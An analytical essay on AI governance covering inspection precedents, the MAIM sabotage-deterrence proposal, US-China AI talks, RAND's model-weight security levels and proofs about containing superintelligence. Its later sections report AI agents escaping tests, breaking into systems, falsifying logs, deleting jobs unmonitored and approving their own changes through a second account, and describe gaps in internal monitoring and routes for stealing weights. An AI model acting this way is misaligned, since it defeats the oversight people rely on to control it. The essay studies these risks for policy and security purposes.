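Nuclear inspectors have already dealt with a country that declared some of its work and hid the rest. Iraq belonged to the NPT and allowed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check its declared nuclear material. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre and found nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings at the same complex. Iraq also built an enrichment plant at Tarmiya and powered it through buried cables from a substation several kilometres away, so the plant appeared to lack the power it needed.

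Foreign intelligence services missed most of this. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, according to the US Air Force's later survey of the air campaign. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty. They had help from a defector, and they could search widely because Iraq had lost the war and the ceasefire required it to accept inspections. The United States and China would not give each other that kind of access unless they had agreed to it beforehand.

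The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, including the right to take environmental samples at places a country has not declared as nuclear sites. Countries have to accept the protocol separately, and some never have.

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows what can happen without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but set up no inspectorate. The Soviet government signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it.

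Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, yet other governments did not learn its full extent until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. This is a serious warning about relying on whistleblowers, because a closed state kept a very large project mostly hidden for over fifteen years, and an AI project could be much smaller.

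Nuclear inspectors have generally been good at checking declared sites, but have depended on defectors, dissidents and intelligence agencies to find many of the undeclared ones. In 1992, the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. After South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs, inspectors examined its records and facilities to confirm that the programme had ended. They also measured Iran's uranium enrichment at Natanz for years, although it was an Iranian opposition group that first made the site public in 2002.

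Detection did not stop North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006. But nuclear weapons have spread much less than many people feared. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, whereas nine have them today. Safeguards are part of the reason, along with military alliances and the difficulty and expense of making a bomb.

An AI inspectorate would have one advantage over the IAEA, because advanced chips come from a handful of factories, while many countries have uranium. But it would have a harder time detecting what had already been hidden, because uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cotton swab years later, and a training run leaves no such residue on the chips or the building. Governments that want the option of a treaty therefore have good reason to start recording now where chips go, since inspectors may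 never find the ones that disappear before the treaty begins.

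## Deterrence by sabotage and the US-China talks

No government has yet agreed to a treaty with inspections. Some strategists think rival states could restrain each other without one, because each can wreck the other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for this. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he moved to Meta. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

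### Why states might sabotage each other's projects

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government would face an emergency if a rival came close to superintelligence. Everyone's survival would be at risk if the rival lost control of the system, and the rival could dominate every other country if it kept control. They therefore expect the government to disable the project rather than wait. A state that understands this has little reason to try for dominance, since it can expect to lose the project before finishing it.

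The possible responses form a ladder, from the least to the most violent:

- espionage, to find out what the rival is building and where it is vulnerable;
- covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the training data or the weights;
- open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or power supply;
- physical attacks on data centres, which the paper considers probably unnecessary;
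- wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers, because AI projects are easy to spy on and damage. They say they are not advocating attacks, and that governments only have to recognise the situation. They also propose ways to make it more stable. Each side should know the other's escalation ladder in advance, so that it does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States should build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. The threat of sabotage would also give states a reason to accept inspections, which could show that a data centre serves only ordinary customers.

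MIRI's draft treaty also permits attacks on dangerous projects, but its members would first agree on what is forbidden and promise not to retaliate. Under MAIM, each government decides for itself when a rival's project justifies an attack, and the rival has not agreed to any limits or promised not to retaliate.

### Seeing the project and drawing a red line

A government can respond to a rival's AI progress only if it notices it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing this progress reliably is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Treaty inspectors would face the same difficulty, though unlike a rival government they would have access to the sites.

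Spies could learn much more from inside a company. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI developers. That may well be true of American companies, whose thousands of employees discuss their work on ordinary devices. It is less clear that the United States could spy as effectively on a Chinese military project. Even a well-placed spy would have to recognise which of many experiments mattered, and the researchers themselves often don't know that until later.

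A government cannot deter a dangerous project that it fails to identify, and it may attack a harmless project that it mistakes for a dangerous one.

Deterrence also requires a line that both sides know not to cross. The paper warns against an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" but does not define when ordinary progress becomes one. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the line is a nuclear attack and everyone can tell when someone has crossed it. AI developers advance by many small steps, none of which seems to justify a war on its own.

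Governments could choose a more definite red line. They could set it at a certain size of training run, but better methods keep reducing the computation a given capability needs. They could also set it at the point where AI systems take over the work of building their successors. This is closer to what people fear, but it happens gradually and inside ordinary offices. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and as far as is publicly known, China responded with talks rather than sabotage. Either China's red line is further away, or the threat of sabotage is weaker than the theory assumes.

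Deterrence can work even when its terms are vague. The United States has never said exactly what it would do if China attacked Taiwan, and the uncertainty gives China a reason for caution. But an invasion of Taiwan would be unmistakable, whereas under MAIM the offence is vague as well as the response.

### Whether sabotage would work in time

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not protect its AI project from sabotage by building its data centre underground. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. A rival could sabotage it during construction, and being underground would not protect it from hackers or disloyal employees.

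This works well against bunkers but less well against dispersal. A developer can store copies of its weights in several places, so destroying one data centre reduces its computing power but leaves it with the model. If developers learn to train efficiently across many sites, an attacker will have to find and disable most of them. The effects of sabotage can also be temporary. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before.

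Better computer security could also weaken deterrence by sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends keeping advanced AI out of the hands of terrorists, which requires companies to protect their weights. Strong enough protection would keep out a rival state's saboteurs too. For now, a company might stop criminals but not the best government hackers. But *Against racing to AGI* points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

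Rapid AI progress could also leave too little time for sabotage. Quiet sabotage takes months of preparation, and leaders need time to weigh the evidence and the risk of war. If self-improving AI systems made a year's progress in a few weeks, a rival might discover the breakthrough too late to prevent it. To be safe, it would have to strike earlier, on weaker evidence, and might hit a harmless project. *Against racing to AGI* nevertheless grants that deterrence, if it held, would slow both sides down and avoid the harms of a race.

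MIRI also doubts that the threat is credible, since bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory. Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They defended the premise that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and argued that the right stabilising measures could redirect the urge to sabotage into deterrence.

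History only partly supports this premise. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969. Neither country attacked, although both regarded a Chinese bomb as a grave threat. Leaders might be bolder if they expected a rival to gain permanent control of the world, and a cyberattack is easier to order than an air raid. But they would first have to believe in superintelligence, and many people in government do not.

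### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The two kinds of deterrence have some things in common. In both, rivals who distrust each other hold back because neither can fully protect what it values. In both, a better defence can be destabilising, since it frees one side to act. The differences are larger:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a rival is too close to superintelligence |
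| When the response has to come | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the offender loses | Its cities and much of its population | Mainly the project |
| What has to survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | A way to reach the rival's project |

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate after being attacked. A country with missile submarines can answer even a devastating surprise attack, so it can wait until an attack has happened. MAIM has no real equivalent, because a rival's superintelligence might be able to block any retaliation. The threatened state therefore has to act before the rival's project succeeds, which means that keeping the peace may require an attack.

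The difference in what the offender loses also greatly affects how reliable the threat has to be. Suppose dominance is worth G to a state, sabotage would cost it L, and q is the probability that a rival's sabotage succeeds in time. Trying for dominance is worthwhile if (1 − q)G > qL, or equivalently if q < G/(G + L). If the loss is a tenth of the prize, the rival has to succeed about 91 per cent of the time to deter the attempt. If the loss is ten times the prize, as it could easily be in a nuclear war, a chance of about 9 per cent is enough.

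For sabotage to succeed, the rival has to notice the project, decide to act and do enough damage. If each of these has a 90 per cent chance, all three happen only 73 per cent of the time, well short of 91 per cent. Sabotage would still stop most single attempts, even though it failed to deter them. But a state that made three independent attempts would have a 61 per cent chance of getting at least one past its rival. Threatening targets other than AI, the top step of the ladder, would increase L and make deterrence much stronger, but it would also bring back the danger of a general war that the lower steps are meant to avoid.

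The calculation leaves out a state's fear of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. A government that thinks it would probably lose control puts a low value on G and needs little deterrence. MAIM would therefore work best between governments that already believe in the danger, which are also the most likely to agree on a treaty.

Even then, deterrence would restrain only states that have something to lose. A criminal group or a small sect has no cities or national projects to threaten, and may not be rational in the way deterrence requires. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and would rely on controls against chip smuggling to keep such groups from building dangerous systems. A poor country with no AI industry could sabotage the leaders' projects without fearing the same in return. A Chinese threat also would not directly stop an American company, which would worry mainly about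 its American competitors. The US government would have to take the threat seriously and order the company to slow down, which it currently has little legal power to do.

### From Woodside to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI accidents, but not about sabotage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), their first high-level discussion of the technology's dangers took place in Woodside, California, in 2023. The US sent a large delegation to Switzerland the next year with high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

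The new Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng then discussed a channel for communicating about AI incidents in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington, according to JawaPos' *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026).

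The White House announced late on 25 September that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), covers the subject in three sentences. China's foreign ministry confirmed both arrangements the next day in a one-page statement, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two armed forces were also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

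Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

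Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced its new limits on renting chips abroad. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the official account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese statement promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough.

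According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed, more specifically, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons, but it would not limit what companies may build. The leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

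### Why neither government wants to slow down

Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). When Xi left Washington four days later, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He explained that he wanted to keep the American lead over China, which he put at a year or more, and did not want to open up American technology to a competitor that was behind.

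The measured lag of the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, is shorter than that, though unreleased American models could make the true lead larger. If Trump is right about the lead, the United States could pause for several months and still be ahead. He treats a large lead as a reason to take fewer precautions, whereas in the race model it lets a developer take more.

China's government has not rejected a slowdown so directly. Xi said in Washington that both countries had "the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good, and he wanted them to work together against its misuse. These statements do not commit China to any limit on development, and he also asked that the two countries stop guarding against each other.

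Much of what outsiders know about Chinese reluctance comes from Americans. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Joe Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as "being a trap". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. A freeze at present levels would leave China in second place, and the United States, which would be proposing the freeze, already denies it chips. Chinese state media and commentators have described the American interest in talks as fear of losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). They also say further American restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

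The export controls therefore hinder the talks somewhat, because they make it harder for Washington to persuade Beijing that a limit on AI would be for safety. The United States could make its proposal more believable by accepting limits on its own companies first, but Trump shows no sign of doing so.

### What the incident channel lacks, and what it could do

The September announcement gave no date for opening the channel and did not make clear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. Neither government has since published a threshold for notification. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo proposed that an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country should count as a notifiable incident. Kyle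 Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Triolo's threshold would cover the break-ins of 2026, including one in which, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent entered a government health data portal. Under Chan's threshold, officials might never have used the channel that year. A low threshold would give both sides practice but also more chances to be embarrassed, and each might be tempted to report as little as possible.

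Governments also cannot share information about incidents they do not know about. Triolo said that both countries would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and then assign technical staff to the channel. No federal law yet requires American developers to report such incidents to the government, although the FRONTIER Act would. Even a company that wants to comply may learn of an incident late. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs.

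The arrangement doesn't limit AI development, so a government could report every accident promptly and still let its companies train whatever they liked. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

The channel could still prevent a war. Suppose an American company's agents escaped during a test and damaged a Chinese data centre. Chinese officials might mistake this for the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and respond in kind. A quick message from Washington with technical evidence that it was an accident would give them a reason to wait. MAIM needs clear communication too, but the lower steps of its ladder depend on deception. If either country practised covert sabotage, the other would have less reason to believe its claim that an attack was an accident.

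The Cold War offers a precedent for starting with a small agreement. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them, and signed their first treaties limiting nuclear arsenals nine years later. The two governments could agree on the hotline while they still disagreed about nearly everything else, though it did not cause the later treaties.

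A hotline is useful only if the other side answers, and China refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence chiefs when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency arises. Regular meetings on testing would help to form that habit, and might also change what each government believes about the danger. In Conitzer's assurance game, those beliefs determine whether holding back is rational. Chinese officials thought runaway AI was an academic worry in 2024, but two years later Xi was raising human control of AI with Trump.

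## Protecting model weights from theft

Espionage is the lowest step on the ladder of deterrence, but a spy inside an AI company could also copy a model's weights. The spy's government would then have a frontier model of its own, whereas sabotage would only deprive a rival of one.

Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

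Theft adds a capable developer who may care little about safety. In the race model, it also shrinks the lead that lets the leader take precautions. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and accepts a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.1 and the leader knows about it, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 per cent. If the leader doesn't know, it stays at 0.6 and the thief overtakes it by choosing a level just under 0.5, so the chance of disaster is slightly over 50 per cent.

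One theft would not close the whole gap, because the leading developer would still have its staff, chips and next experiments. But the gap might stay narrower for longer than it does after distillation. Developers that rely on distillation slow down when they have nobody left to copy, while a thief whose stolen model can do AI research could continue alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) treats a company close to automating its research as a primary case for the strongest protection. Weights also remain at risk during a pause, since OpenAI still had valuable weights to protect after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

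### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry, and identified 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights. It then defined five security levels (SLs) according to which attackers each should usually stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protections it adds |
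|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic encryption of the weights, records of who had access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that lets them use the weights without copying them, approval by several people |
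| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that protect the weights while the model runs |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence |

At the higher security levels, RAND assumes that attackers will get through some of the defences, so it asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of stopping an attacker, the attacker would get through all of them 25 per cent of the time at SL3, 6 per cent at SL4 and 0.4 per cent at SL5. Real layers are rarely fully independent, because one trusted employee may have permission to pass several of them.

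The size of the file helps the defenders. A one-terabyte file takes about two hours to leave through a connection of one gigabit per second, but three months at one megabit per second. The slower connection can still carry about 30,000 tokens of text a second, enough for a thousand employees who each receive 30. A large public service might produce 400 million tokens a second. That would require about 13 gigabits per second, enough to send out the whole file in about ten minutes. This difference may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

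The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels. Opinions about the top of the scale ranged from believing that SL3 protections would stop any attacker to believing that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND therefore defines SL5 only as security that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those states' operations.

### Where the companies stand

AI companies do not usually say which level they have reached. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded that defending against advanced state-backed attackers needed more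 investment and cooperation with government, while OpenAI said it used multiple layers of protection, including AI tools.

The rating is plausible, because Anthropic has described similar limits. Despite the similar name, its ASL-3 safeguards are aimed at a narrower set of attackers than RAND's SL3. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of a company document, explains that they cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They exclude sophisticated insiders, as they did in 2025, and also states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could currently stop those attackers. It listed ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, a requirement that two people approve access, and a list of the only programs allowed to run.

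Some practices elsewhere have been much looser. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentioned that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, a practice RAND rules out at SL2 and above.

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier company's weights. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was a Meta model in 2023, and the second came from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Meta had shared its model with researchers and Mistral had shared its own with early customers, so neither leak seems to have required a break-in. The lack of known state thefts is only mildly reassuring, since skilled state-backed intruders often go unnoticed for years.

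Anthropic had an intrusion in April 2026, when contractors at companies that label its data obtained a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview. They had access to that model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and it reported that nobody had reached the weights or customers' data. If the contractors had copied the weights, cutting off their access would not have stopped them from using the model.

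Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers can use better models too. Its defences against distillation also make theft more attractive, because they make distillation, the easier way to copy Claude, more expensive. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If so, a company that met SL3 in 2024 and changed nothing would stop fewer of these attackers today.

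### What the top level would take

RAND warned in 2024 that some of the work needed for SL5 could take years and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, wants any company to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the first draft of its standard, though this does not mean they endorse it.

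Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their draft would put all of a company's work on its most capable models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each of which would occupy a single building and run only code the company had tested and signed. Larger data transfers between enclaves would have to use encrypted disks. Staff with the highest clearance would work in pairs, in buildings that follow US government rules for handling secret intelligence.

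Several things needed for SL5 are missing. Today's AI chips do not meet all of the draft's requirements, and manufacturers need years to change their designs. Nobody can reliably detect training data that an attacker has altered to corrupt a model. It is also unclear whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without the government's legal powers. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, so the model that most needs SL5 could be built before SL5 is in place.

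Tight security slows research. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience far more than SL3, though its experts disagreed widely about by how much. Following the SL5 draft could prevent a company from training one model across several data centres, since such training normally needs constant, fast communication between them. One speculative alternative is to carry disks between the sites once a day.

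Suppose a company has a six-month lead and stronger security would slow its research by a fifth. Over a year, it would lose 2.4 months of that lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead and the new security would certainly prevent it, adopting the security would preserve more of the company's expected lead only if the chance of theft that year were above 40 per cent. The public should want the security even if theft is much less likely, because other people would also suffer if a careless developer got the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes the same point about incentives, and recommends that governments share the cost or guarantee to buy from secure suppliers. A rule that bound every frontier developer would also stop any of them from gaining an advantage by leaving its weights exposed.

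### When the intruder is the model

Most of these defences assume that the thief is human. Companies cannot vet a model by interviewing its references, as they can with a job candidate, and they have already given their models a great deal of access. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude writes over 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code. It also warns that a malicious employee could use an otherwise well-behaved model to pass its own weights to a foreign government.

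An AI agent often uses the credentials of the employee who started it, so its actions can look like ordinary work. Requiring a second person's approval also gives less protection if both people rely on the same model's advice, or if an agent can pose as the second person. In one AISI test described by rud.is, an agent used another account it controlled to support its own software change.

Companies therefore have to watch what their models do, and Anthropic's monitoring had large gaps in August. It checked every exchange in one category of agent work and a quarter of the important actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of most other internal traffic in which models used tools. At that rate, even a monitor that detected theft in every relevant exchange it checked would have only an 18 per cent chance of catching a theft spread over 100 exchanges. On one highly sensitive cluster,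 unmonitored agents deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that copies itself out or sabotages research as a distinct kind of insider. They think most defences against spies would also help against such a model, and they leave measures designed specifically for it to later versions of the standard. They are right about physical limits, since a slow connection delays a stolen file whether a person or a model sends it. Code signing is less dependable when a model writes the code and helps to test it. Keeping the weights in the building also would not stop a model from secretly sabotaging the experiments researchers use to judge whether its successor is safe.

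### Letting inspectors in

Companies have good reason to keep their defences secret, and now they sometimes have to hide them from their own models too. Anthropic omitted some weaknesses in its monitoring from the August report, partly to keep them out of future training data. It also withheld caveats about six of its ten controls on the weights without saying which six, so outside readers cannot tell how well any one control works.

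One answer is to show the secrets to a reviewer who can publish a judgement. Anthropic gave METR all the text it had removed from the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and asked whether the removals were appropriate. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) used material that the public could not see, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Inspection can also improve security. Early in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

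Embedded evaluators add to the number of insiders who could leak a developer's secrets. RAND's restricted interfaces partly solve this problem, because evaluators can question and test a model through them without being able to copy it. Know-how is harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give away a valuable training method, whereas nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. Inspectors can therefore work near the weights fairly safely, but those who read the training code could remember what they learn and leak it.

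The conflict between security and inspection matters most for a treaty. MIRI's draft treaty would have American and Chinese inspectors examine a developer's code together, while SL5 security would keep a rival state's officials out of the building. Inspectors could test claims about the code without reading it by using the hashes and neutral data centres proposed for checking declared computing. Shielding that stops electronic signals from leaking would interfere with detailed measurements inside the building, but inspectors could still meter the building's total electricity use from outside.

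The two aims fit together well in one respect. An SL5 site would have very few connections through which data could leave, each with a strict speed limit, and treaty inspectors want to install network taps at such points. Companies now designing these buildings could leave space for the inspectors' equipment, which would be far easier than adding it after the site opened.

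## Whether a superintelligence could be confined or proved safe

Measures that protect model weights cover only the routes that people anticipated. A superintelligence might find other routes, or persuade staff to open one. Some researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that would work no matter how capable the system was, such as a test that catches every harmful program or a mathematical proof of safety.

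### Why no test works for every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 has no general solution. Running the program doesn't always give the answer, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

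Turing's argument works by contradiction. Suppose someone has written Halt(T, I), which always gives the correct answer to whether program T stops when it receives input I. A programmer could then use Halt to write a program called Contrary. Contrary reads the text of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text. Contrary runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary receives its own text, it runs forever if Halt's answer is that it will stop, and it stops if Halt's answer is that it will run forever. Halt is wrong in both cases, so nobody can write a version of Halt that is always correct.

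Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect test for harm would solve the same problem:

1. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) always finishes and correctly answers whether program R, given data D about the world, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Running T on I in isolation harms nobody, but it may or may not stop.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then does something known to harm people. It reaches the harmful step only if T stops.
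4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer is "harmful" exactly when T stops, so Harm solves the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

For example, T could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists. A perfect harm test would settle the question by classifying HaltHarm as dangerous or safe.

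Alfonseca and colleagues connect harm to containment by defining a system as containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program that a computer can run. It follows that no single algorithm can contain every such system. They add that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived, because Rice's theorem of 1953 extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do. That inference is weak, since people routinely judge ability from performance without a test that works for every possible program.

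### What the proof leaves open

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues does not rule out showing that a particular program is safe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, makes this point with an analogy: no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have also proved important properties of particular programs, including an operating system. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey that is very pessimistic about confinement, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs.

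The proof also does not rule out a cautious checker. The definition of "containable" requires a strategy to stop every harmful action and allow every harmless one. Without the second requirement, a checker can accept only programs that it proves safe within a time limit, such as an hour, and reject everything else. It would reject the HaltHarm program built around the prime-number search, even if that program is harmless because the search never ends. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explains that any algorithm for the halting problem must fail on infinitely many cases, but it can fail on some of them by giving no answer, and it may be right about other cases.

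A time limit also deals with a practical complaint by Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the proof. According to the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, he said that people might be unable to tell whether a containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain it. With a time limit, they would treat the lack of an answer by the deadline as a rejection. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checkers are possible, but expect "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". A cautious checker's unavoidable errors can all be false alarms.

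Restricting a program enough to prove it safe makes it less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification, the field that proves programs correct, works only for highly restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They think a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty needs rich data about the world and the freedom to run any program. CSER answers that designers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary. This is true in principle, but today's AI agents routinely write and run new programs, and much of their value comes from doing so.

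In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) proposed building AI from parts that already have proofs. They start from the fact that an ordinary neural network always finishes, because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications for each input. In principle, testers could therefore check it by trying every input. This is hopeless in practice because an input of L bits has 2^L possible values. At eight bits per character, 38 characters allow about 3 × 10^91 inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

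Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that no rejected output is released, but the guarantee helps only if the judge rejects the right outputs, and they admit that defining such a judge is the main difficulty. An AI agent also runs its model repeatedly, so a series of individually approved outputs can have a combined effect that the judge never checked, and the process may never end. To restore the guarantee that it ends, they would add a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps.

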